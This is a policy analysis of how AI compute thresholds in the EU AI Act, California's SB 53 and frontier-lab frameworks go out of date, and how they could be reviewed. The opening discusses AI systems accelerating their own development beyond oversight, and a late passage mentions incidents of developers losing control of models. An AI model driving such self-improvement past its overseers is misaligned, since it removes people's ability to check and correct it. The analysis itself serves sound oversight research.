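The danger of automated AI research is that AI systems speed up their own development until safeguards and oversight can't keep up, and no set of exam questions measures that. Anthropic therefore considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation.

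Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress in overall capabilities. The new rate must be twice what Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, so a brief jump between two models doesn't raise the baseline. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

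Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold in a year. This takes much more than doubling each researcher's productivity, because research also depends on chips and on experiments that take time to run, and twice the work doesn't usually produce twice the progress.

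The indicator is slow to give a clear signal. After three months, normal progress in this example would have multiplied effective compute by about 1.7, and progress at twice that rate would have multiplied it by 3. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so one quarter's data wouldn't distinguish the two rates. After a year the gap is ninefold and obvious, but a developer that waited that long would already have gone through the acceleration it was watching for. Anthropic can act earlier because its definition covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one, though an expectation is again a matter of judgement.

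It is also hard to know what would have happened without AI. Suppose that progress from other sources falls by half while AI tools make up the difference. The overall pace stays the same, but would halve without the tools. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that such a case would not cross the threshold, because a steady pace is not a sign of runaway progress. That was its second revision of the definition in about three months, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

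OpenAI set its own Critical level for self-improvement higher. One of its indicators is that models improve by a full generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and that this pace lasts several months. At that speed, the company would go through three more generations of models during three months of confirmation, before the indicator was met. The framework also has an earlier indicator, a research agent with superhuman ability, but using it raises the same problem of testing for an ability directly.

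## Working out how fast a threshold goes out of date

Even a well-chosen compute threshold becomes less accurate over time, because developers' budgets and methods each change while the threshold stays the same.

Budget drift occurs because developers spend more and use more compute every year, so more models cross a fixed compute threshold and a law aimed at the frontier starts to cover models well behind it. Efficiency drift occurs because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability every year, so a law aimed at that ability starts to miss models that have it. Both drifts add to any errors the threshold had at the start.

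Which kind of drift matters more depends on the law's aim. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so budget drift is its main problem. The treaty proposals target a fixed level of danger, so efficiency drift matters more to them. California has both problems because its definitions are supposed to follow the frontier, but its law is also meant to manage catastrophic risk. In the same year, its threshold of 10^26 operations can be too low for the first aim and too high for the second.

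Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a tenth the size of the largest run in about 17 months. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is already about a fiftieth of the largest run Epoch AI lists, xAI's Grok 4, which used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

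### The compute a capability needs

Efficiency drift follows a simple formula if methods improve at a steady rate:

compute needed after t years = C0 / g^t

C0 is the compute a capability needs at the start, and g is the factor by which better methods cut that requirement each year. If C0 is 10^26 operations and g is 3, the requirement after three years is about 3.7 × 10^24 (10^26 divided by 27), which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If g is 6, the requirement is about 4.6 × 10^23 (10^26 divided by 216), which is less than five times the EU's indicative figure for any general-purpose model.

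The formula also shows how long a safety margin lasts. If a rule-maker sets the threshold at a third of the compute that a capability now needs, the margin is gone after one year at g = 3 and after about seven months at g = 6.

### Why estimates of g range from 3 to 60

In 2024, Anson Ho and other researchers published what became the standard estimate, a g of about 3. It covers only pre-training and uses data from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures, about 4 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in 2025, and about 3 from Gundlach and colleagues. These support the estimate less than they seem to, because Amodei was guessing and Gundlach and colleagues worked from the price of running models, not the compute needed to train them.

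Ho and colleagues got a higher figure in 2025 from the capability scale described earlier. Among frontier models, b, the term for the quality of methods, rose by about 0.297 units a year. With k, the slope of capability against compute, at 0.168:

g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, a modest change in k has a large effect on g. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a g of about 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a g of about 20. Ho and colleagues therefore report a range of 1 to 50 for g, and say they don't know why the Llama 3.1 slope is so low.

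The highest figures come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lead author of the treaty draft described earlier. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) measured how fast later developers reduced the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of ability. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, in steps of five points, he tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it. At the median level, the requirement fell 16-fold a year. A mean that weighted some levels more heavily, by his own judgement, was about 60-fold a year.

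The results for single levels run from about 2 to about 30,000, which is a bad sign for the method. The highest result is for a score of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 reached first with a huge training run and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less compute. It is implausible that methods improved that much in a week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the mean fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so outliers explain only part of the result. He also compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the compute, or roughly a 40-fold improvement a year, though it reasoned at greater length and so cost more to run.

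Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues, argued in reply that 16 to 60 is too high. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models save training compute by using more inference compute. He agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up. His forecast and Scher's were fairly close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored about 66 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Scher predicted that the lowest-compute model to reach 65 within a year would use 1.9 × 10^23, a 20-fold fall, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall.

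Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that gives its author's views rather than the institute's, collects these estimates and adds a best guess of 10. The table shows the formula's result for each.

| Estimate | g | Stated range | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold | What 10^26 becomes in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^24 |
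| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI essay, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 12 months | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Scher, median level | 16 | None given | 10 months | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Scher, best guess | 20 | 2 to 200 | 9 months | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Scher, weighted mean | 60 | None given | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last figure in the table is hard to believe, because a single H100 chip at 40 per cent utilisation could do 4.6 × 10^20 operations in about two weeks. Scher's best guess covers only the following year, and a rate measured over two unusual years probably shouldn't be used in the formula to project three more.

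Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, and the Epoch AI essay cites a calculation that early reasoning models alone brought roughly a tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Catching up to an existing capability also differs from progress at the frontier, which is how fast better methods raise the best available capability when compute stays the same. Followers know the goal is reachable, and they can train on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, while Scher included them.

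Sparse data and convenient assumptions account for much of the rest. The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The essay's author, who worked on that estimate, now calls the assumption clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting it could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth.

Gains may also depend on the size of the training run. In experiments the essay describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If better methods help large runs most, the formula overstates how far a compute requirement will fall, because each new method applies to a smaller run than the one before. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a hundred million times below California's threshold, so nobody can yet calculate the correction.

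The catch-up rate is the right one for a threshold aimed at a particular capability, because the regulator needs to know how little compute, as the law counts it, is enough to reproduce a capability that already exists. The rate should include gains from distillation, since the European count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. Scher's figures measure this rate but probably overstate it, for the reasons Shah gives. A regulator could reasonably plan for the compute needed to fall by a factor of 3 per year in the slow case and 20 in the fast case. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would then need between 5 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25 in a year.

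### Forecasting how many models cross the line

Budget drift is easier to see in past data. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, developers had trained only two models with more than 10^23 operations in 2020, but they released over 40 in 2023 alone. A threshold of 10^23 operations that covered only frontier models in 2020 would have covered dozens of models three years later.

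Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the same process for the thresholds now in use. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, and then worked forward from the total supply of computing power:

1. They assumed that compute for all AI work grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3, the historical growth in training compute, and 3.4, from a forecast of chip production and data-centre building that they trusted three times as much.
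2. They assigned 40 per cent of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.
3. They assumed that the largest run of each year takes between about 5 and 50 per cent of the training compute, with lower shares more likely as more companies reach the frontier.
4. They divided the training compute by model size in line with past patterns. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90 per cent, those in the next factor of ten get about 9 per cent, and so on.
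5. They drew models at random in each size range until its share ran out, counted how many exceeded each threshold, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The first three columns of counts are running totals, and the last covers only the models released that year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
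|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The forecast is for 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the American one. Each year adds more models than the last, although the percentage growth slows. The number of models that a law covers may differ from these counts. European duties don't apply to a model available only in China, for instance, but they can apply to a company that modifies someone else's model. The forecast ignores modified versions. The database also omits many less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier.

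The last column describes what Kumar and Manning call a frontier-connected threshold. In their example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model and, for the next three months, covers any new model that uses at least a tenth of its compute. The median number of models covered stays at 14 to 16 a year. A cutoff of about a third of the largest model's compute covers 6 to 8, and a cutoff of about a thirtieth covers 20 to 24.

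This stability comes largely from the method. Suppose the largest run takes 16 per cent of the year's training compute, near the middle of the assumed range, and models within a factor of ten of it average about 0.39 times its size. Together these models use 90 per cent of the year's compute, so there are 0.9 / (0.16 × 0.39), or about 14 of them, whether the largest run is 10^26 or 10^28. The forecast makes the same assumptions about shares every year, so its count stays almost the same. The real counts for 2020 to 2023 varied much more, at 7, 19, 16 and 11. A regulator could still plan its staffing more easily with a threshold set relative to the largest run than with a fixed one, but the threshold would rise past the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability. At fivefold growth, the world's largest model falls below the threshold after about 17 months, although it is no less dangerous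 than before. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its distance from the frontier.

### What Epoch AI's counts can confirm

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell within their 90 per cent intervals. They call this considerable evidence, but it is weaker than they suggest because they had fitted the method to data from those years. Some intervals were also very wide, such as 36 to 128 for models above 10^23 by the end of 2023, when the real figure was 54. Their estimate of 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 was close to the 24 in Epoch AI's data, but they had fixed the size of that year's largest model at its known value.

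Later counts are a fairer test. Epoch AI lists 33 models estimated at 10^25 operations or more, plus 22 that it thinks are below the line but can't confidently rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025. The forecast for the end of that year was 32 to 64, so the count had reached the bottom of the interval about six months early. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26, Grok 3 and (speculatively) Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's separate figure for the largest run adds Grok 4, for a total of three, and the forecast was 3 to 11. These counts are compatible with the forecast, but they can't show whether the median was right or test the much larger numbers predicted for 2026 and later.

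A later count may not settle the matter either, because efficiency gains also distort the count. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method also assumes that models of similar ability used similar compute, so it overestimates the compute of newer models as training methods improve. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch AI gives no figure for reasoning models such as o1 and o3, but includes them in its count because they probably build on models at least as capable as GPT-4o.

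Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts with the largest training run, projecting its size from investment, chip performance and training time, then distributes other models below it according to the historical pattern. Its median forecast is around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure is about 10 if investment stalls and about 80 if it booms. The agreement between the medians is somewhat reassuring, but both forecasts use the same database, so they share its gaps. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23, but only 156 of them met its standard for notability. It also counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it, DeepSeek-R1, as one model, so a regulator that counted them separately would have more models to review.

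### What efficiency does for leaders and followers

The two drifts affect developers differently depending on their budgets. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines better methods and cheaper chips into one measure, the performance a developer gets per dollar of training compute. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

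Such improvement has an access effect, meaning that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of chip performance per dollar about every two years. If that continues and g is 3, the same capability would cost about $900,000 after three years, or about $115,000 if g is 6. Most of that fall comes from the developer needing fewer operations, so a compute threshold cannot detect it. The rest comes from cheaper chips, which let more developers afford 10^26 operations and so add to budget drift.

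The same money also buys a more capable model over time (the performance effect). Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year at constant compute. At that rate, a model trained just below a threshold would be 0.9 units more capable than one trained with the same compute three years earlier, which is most of the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. New exempt models therefore become more capable every year even though the law has not changed.

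The biggest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, and Pilz and colleagues conclude that they will usually discover new abilities first, including most of the dangerous ones. A high threshold can therefore give early warning, because regulators who examine the few largest models can learn of a dangerous ability before smaller developers can reproduce it. If chips improve as above, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need about 3.2 years to reproduce it at g = 3, 2.2 years at g = 6 and 1.4 years at g = 20. After that, the same threshold does nothing to control the ability. Pilz and colleagues say that overseeing large developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

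These periods assume that all developers have the same methods and train their own models. Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, which slows followers down. If a company publishes its model's weights or has them stolen, the warning period ends at once. Followers can also catch up on tasks where improvement beyond a certain point isn't useful. For example, programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute gives their developers almost no advantage.

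Whether an old capability stays dangerous depends on what defenders can do with newer models. In cybersecurity, leading developers might use their best models to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models, and a threshold for a particular level of hacking skill could then safely rise. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works as well in biology, where even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for an agent that a weaker model helped to design. The danger there remains while the compute needed to reach the capability keeps falling.

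### Pass marks age too

Thresholds based on test scores instead of compute also go out of date. Ho and colleagues report that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, which means the best models all score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Recent benchmarks have mostly lasted one to two years.

Suppose a regulator sets a pass mark of 50 per cent on a new benchmark when the best model scores 5 per cent, and 14 months later the best model scores 98 per cent. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, scores rise slowly near zero and quickly in the middle. If capability rises steadily, the best score is about 19 per cent after three months and reaches the pass mark after about six. Ho and colleagues also warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all the scores are still near the bottom of the curve.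 A regulator who wants a lasting test would be most tempted to adopt a benchmark at this stage.

How saturation affects a threshold again depends on the threshold's aim. If a pass mark is meant to identify frontier models, it covers too many models once ordinary ones reach it. If it marks a real danger, it is still in the right place, because a model that passes is as dangerous as it would have been when the test was new. But a saturated test can't be used to decide when a second, stricter set of safeguards is due. The mark also loses its meaning if developers train their models for the test and scores rise faster than the ability they are supposed to represent.

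### Who pays for each error

Over-inclusion wastes money and can also make the public less safe. Kumar and Manning's medians imply roughly 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. At the invented price of $1 million per examination from the earlier worked example, developers' yearly bill would rise from $22 million to $48 million. That is small compared with the cost of the models, but regulators would find it harder to hire more specialists than developers would to pay the bill. If a regulator's staff stays the same size, each model gets less than half as much attention, including the few at the frontier that most need it.

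Under-inclusion mainly harms people who have no dealings with the developer, such as patients in a hospital whose computers stop working after an attack. It also puts large developers at a disadvantage, because a smaller competitor can sell the same ability without the same duties. Legislators will probably hear far more about budget drift than about efficiency drift, because the companies caught by an outdated threshold can show them its costs, while the future victims of a model that slipped under it don't know who they are.

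## Reviewing and updating the threshold

A reviewer has to decide whether an ageing threshold should follow the frontier or a fixed capability before choosing a new number. The threshold has to rise to follow the frontier but fall to follow a fixed capability, so no single change can correct both kinds of drift.

Take a threshold of 10^26 operations. Assume that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, and that better methods cut the compute a capability needs to a third each year. After three years, the two aims give these numbers:

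following the frontier: 10^26 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^28

following the capability: 10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

After three years, the first is about 3,400 times the second, because the gap grows 15-fold every year. This assumes an efficiency gain near the bottom of the published estimates. If methods improve sixfold a year, the three-year gap is 27,000 times, and if they improve twentyfold a year, it is a million times.

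Consider a model trained at the end of those three years with 10^27 operations. Under the higher threshold it is exempt, because it used less than a tenth of the compute that triggers any duty. But it also used 270 times as much as developers by then need for the capability that worried legislators when they chose 10^26. The lower threshold covers this model, along with a great many others. (Kumar and Manning's median forecast already has 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.)

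Leaving the threshold at 10^26 produces both kinds of error at once, because after three years it is 125 times too low for the first aim and 27 times too high for the second. Moving it to the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 2.2 × 10^26, would still leave it wrong by a factor of 58 for both aims.

### The purpose of the law decides the direction

A law meant to show the government what the most advanced developers are doing needs a threshold that rises over time. The regulator stops receiving information about older models as they fall below the threshold, but it has already had a chance to examine them. The threshold needs to fall instead if the law is meant to keep the public from getting help with biological weapons.

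Pistillo and colleagues note that a government could also raise or remove a threshold if society develops adequate protection or if models trained with that much compute prove safe. So a reviewer tracking a capability has to ask both how much less compute it now needs and whether it is still as dangerous.

California's two attempts at a frontier AI law show that the wording of an update clause can affect whether officials raise or lower a threshold. Both direct officials to keep the definition in line with technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, specified models that "pose a significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms". SB 53, which is now in force, instead refers to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Given the same evidence of falling compute requirements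 and growing budgets, an official would have good reason to lower the 10^26 threshold under SB 1047 and to raise it under SB 53.

A law with both aims needs two thresholds. One could rise with the frontier and trigger the full set of duties, while the other falls as efficiency improves and triggers a lighter requirement, such as a quick test for one named capability. Starting from 10^26, the second threshold would reach 10^23, the EU's indicative figure for any general-purpose model, in a little over six years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and in less than four if it improves sixfold. By then a compute threshold would exclude hardly any general-purpose models, and the law would need another basis, such as testing or controls on dangerous data.

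### Seven ways to change the number

The table compares the main mechanisms. The entries are inferences from how each one works.

| Mechanism | Speed | Predictability for developers | Legitimacy | Exposure to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | Depends on the interval | The date is certain, the result is not | Depends on who decides | Peaks before each known date |
| Review after an event | Fast, if somebody notices the event | Low | Depends on who decides | Shifts to whether the event has happened |
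| Formula | Immediate | High | Legislators approve it once, in advance | Heavy while they write it, light afterwards |
| Frontier-linked threshold | Immediate | Low to medium, because it depends on another company's training run | Legislators approve it once, in advance | Light, though the leading company can move the line |
| Expiry date | Slow | Low as the date approaches | High, because legislators must vote again | Very heavy, because opponents only have to delay |
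| Agency rule-making | Months to a year or more | Medium | Medium, because unelected officials decide, subject to comments and courts | Steady and mostly technical |
| Return to the legislature | Often a year or more | Low | Highest | Heavy, and open to bargains over unrelated matters |

A law can combine several of these approaches. A calendar review only sets when someone must look at the threshold, so the law must also say who may change it. California, for example, requires a yearly review but leaves any change to the legislature.

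The longer the interval between reviews, the further a threshold meant to follow the frontier falls behind it. Just before an annual review, the threshold is too low by a factor of about five, and before a three-yearly review, by a factor of 125. A rule-maker can reduce the error by setting the threshold for the middle of the interval. With annual reviews, this means setting it 2.2 times higher than the frontier justifies today, so that it is too high by that factor at the start of the year and too low by the same factor at the end.

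An event can trigger an early review. If the law targets a capability, the natural trigger is a model below the threshold matching the reference model on the skill that matters. If the law targets the frontier, the trigger might be the number of covered models exceeding what the regulator's staff can examine. DeepSeek-V3 would have been an obvious trigger for the EU, since it came near the state of the art with about a third of the Act's compute threshold. Outsiders must be able to see that the event has happened, because a trigger based on a company's private test results would let the company decide when the review starts.

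A formula can update the threshold without further decisions, unless it proves wrong. Pistillo and colleagues discuss a threshold in effective compute, measured relative to the methods of a particular year, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A limit of 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency would then fall automatically, in actual operations, as methods improve. They point out that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute and that it ignores new defences. Errors in the assumed rate of improvement also compound. If the formula assumes a threefold gain each year and the true figure is sixfold, the threshold is eight times too high after three years. Governments can link pensions to prices because a statistics office publishes a price index that most people accept, but algorithmic efficiency has only a handful of research estimates, which range from 3-fold to 60-fold a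 year.

A frontier-linked threshold moves the other way, rising as the largest training run grows. It avoids the efficiency estimate but requires knowing the size of that run, which the leading company usually keeps secret. It also lets one company's decision change another's duties. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run. If the leader moves from 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, and a rival's new model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations is no longer covered, even though it is no safer. Because the formula depends only on compute, a wasteful training run raises the threshold as much as an efficient one of the same size.

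Expiry dates counter inertia, the usual reason that old thresholds survive. The consequence of expiry matters more than the date. If the duties lapse, companies that dislike them have a strong reason to delay the vote on a new threshold. If the threshold instead drops to a lower number that few people want, those companies have a reason to help legislators agree on a better one. The second design is much safer for the public, but it penalizes developers even when the legislature is merely slow.

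However the threshold is reviewed, companies will press to raise it and future victims can't oppose them, so a review that relies on public comments will tend to favour an increase. A regulator can partly correct for this by commissioning its own estimate of how much compute the relevant capability now needs, and publishing it before companies submit their views.

### Making sure that somebody acts

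A power to update the threshold is useful only if someone exercises it. Pistillo and colleagues warn that when governments have been slow to update definitions for emerging technologies, the definitions have become useless or even counterproductive. Part of the delay in the United States is procedural, because an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects comments and then issues the final version. Congress could authorise a faster route, in which the agency issues the rule first and takes comments afterwards. This suits a threshold quite well, because a new number is easy to state and to reverse. But companies newly covered by the law would have to start complying before the agency had answered their objections, so the faster route is easier to defend for a reporting duty than for a ban.

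Setting deadlines for reviews seems to help. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. It found that agencies were more likely to carry out a review when they had a clear interval, such as at least once every set number of years. Every agency surveyed also reported that periodic reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time, and more often where the underlying science was changing. This is weak evidence that reviews improve rules, since the agencies were judging their own reviews and "some of the time" is a low bar.

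Staff at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation also known as LawAI, turned this into advice for California. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, recommended four techniques to a working group that was advising the governor on frontier AI:

- a clause stating the purpose of the definition
- periodic reviews
- a designated body capable of doing the updating
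- the information and expertise which that body needs.

They also advised pairing compute thresholds with tiered requirements, several definitions and exemptions, so that one number doesn't have to do all the work.

The purpose clause gives an official a legal basis for choosing between a threshold of 1.25 × 10^28 and one of 3.7 × 10^24, though it is the part a drafter could most easily treat as a formality. Without the clause, either choice invites a lawsuit from opponents. The official must still estimate growth rates, but a clear clause makes it hard to change the law's purpose unnoticed.

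The body designated to update the threshold needs the power to demand compute totals from developers, since public estimates omit most of the models that matter. It also needs staff who can tell a real efficiency gain from a benchmark result a developer has trained for. Pistillo and colleagues list hiring, training and consultation as ways to get that expertise. Consultation is the cheapest, but many of the top experts on frontier training work for the companies the threshold covers.

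Legislators who are wary of letting an agency set the threshold could limit how far it can change it. For example, the agency might be allowed to move the threshold by up to a factor of five each year, in the direction that the purpose clause requires, while larger changes would need the legislature's approval. That would be enough to keep pace with the frontier at its recent growth rate, and it would limit the damage from one bad decision.

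### The European dispute over 10^25

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act directs it to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a measure the Commission uses to amend technical parts of an EU law, under powers given by that law.

The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as developments that might call for a change, although the first is a reason to lower the threshold and the second a reason to raise it. On balance, the wording suggests that the threshold should follow the frontier, because it refers to the state of the art and the Act compares models with the most advanced ones. But the Commission decides when a change is "necessary", and the article sets no date for a review.

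Once the Commission has adopted a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object. Either can block the act or extend the period by another three months. The act can take effect sooner only if both confirm that they won't object. At fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training run grows about 1.5 times in three months and 2.2 times in six, so the threshold loses little accuracy during this procedure. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

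The Commission came under pressure to use this power before the duties took effect. In a document dated 20 January 2025, the French government asked it to update the threshold, along with the other criteria and indicators, by 2 August that year, as Bertuzzi and Comte reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (2025). France also wanted a pause in new legislation, and a delegated act would have updated the threshold without any.

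France wanted to protect Mistral AI, one of the start-ups its economy ministry was trying to promote. A month later, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed Mistral's Large 2 among the models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25. Outside estimates put Mistral's models below 10^26, so raising the threshold tenfold would probably release the company from the systemic-risk duties. By July 2025 Germany was also pushing for an increase, and Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) described both governments' aim as easing the burden on local firms.

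That motive doesn't make the request wrong. When negotiators chose 10^25, it was about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. To keep the threshold at the same level relative to the largest model, the Commission would have had to raise it about 25-fold, to roughly 2.5 × 10^26, which is half of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. But this increase would not catch efficient models like DeepSeek-V3, and would probably exempt more of them. The Commission would then have to designate more models one by one.

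According to Bertuzzi, some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supported revising the threshold together with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Act already lets providers contest a model's classification, but only in exceptional cases. If rebuttal became easier, the Commission could keep the threshold fairly low and remove the classification from models that evidence showed to be harmless, so companies would have less need for a higher threshold.

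The Commission responded slowly. According to Pinsent Masons, it said in March 2025 that its AI Office would clarify how it classifies models with systemic risk, drawing on work by the Joint Research Centre. The July 2025 guidelines settled how to count compute but left the threshold at 10^25. The Commission then promised to brief national governments on its plans for the threshold at the European AI Board meeting on 18 September. It preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

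In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published a study it had commissioned on compute thresholds in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed that the threshold change over time, with regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Regular reviews would supply the timetable that Article 51(3) lacks.

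An internal Commission note from early February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, behind procedural rules for enforcement, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note also moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, though it was unclear whether that meant no action in 2026. If the threshold is going to rise, the Commission would do better to review the criteria first, because it would use them to designate capable models that the higher threshold misses.

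By 9 April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months. He saw a conflict between keeping the law adaptable and keeping it predictable for companies. A published review date would ease this conflict, because companies could at least plan for when the number might change.

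Parliament and the Council left the threshold unchanged when they amended many parts of the AI Act that summer. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, and none of its 43 amending points changes Article 51 or the annex on designation. One point restates the rules on delegated acts and preserves the power to change the threshold through them. Another requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, which could help with a review, although the money still depends on the ordinary budget process.

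The European Commission now has better advice available. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced on 1 June a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose work includes model classification. The Commission also lists compute measurement among the panel's areas of expertise. In October, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. That month Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments, according to عرب 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. She pointed to the panel's recommendations and to guidance for companies on evaluating their models, but the report mentions no new threshold.

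The threshold in force in December 2026 is very probably still 10^25. Article 51 gave that figure in early September, and any change the Commission adopted after that would normally have needed at least three months to take effect, but one adopted in the summer could have entered into force in the autumn. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 20 November, mentions no such change, but this is weak evidence because it is mainly about the Omnibus. The Commission may also be preparing a draft. If frontier compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training run now uses about twenty times as much compute as the largest did when France first asked for an update.

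### California's annual review

American officials once had more power to change the compute threshold than they do today. Under President Biden's executive order, 10^26 operations was an interim figure, and the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to update it "as needed on a regular basis". President Trump revoked the order before any update took effect, but the interim figure remains in state law.

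SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division in California's government and authorised it to update the bill's compute thresholds, as Pistillo and colleagues describe. Officials would have done so through annual regulations. An earlier version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General, but legislators removed it. Under the law that passed, the California Department of Technology assesses the evidence every year and recommends whether and how to change the definitions, but only the legislature can make the changes.

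Legislators had a defensible reason to keep the decision about changing the threshold for themselves. The threshold determines which companies have legal duties and face penalties, and voters can remove a legislator who gets it wrong. Keeping the decision in the legislature also protects the threshold from an official who wants to weaken the law without repealing it. The drawback is that updates take longer and are more likely never to happen.

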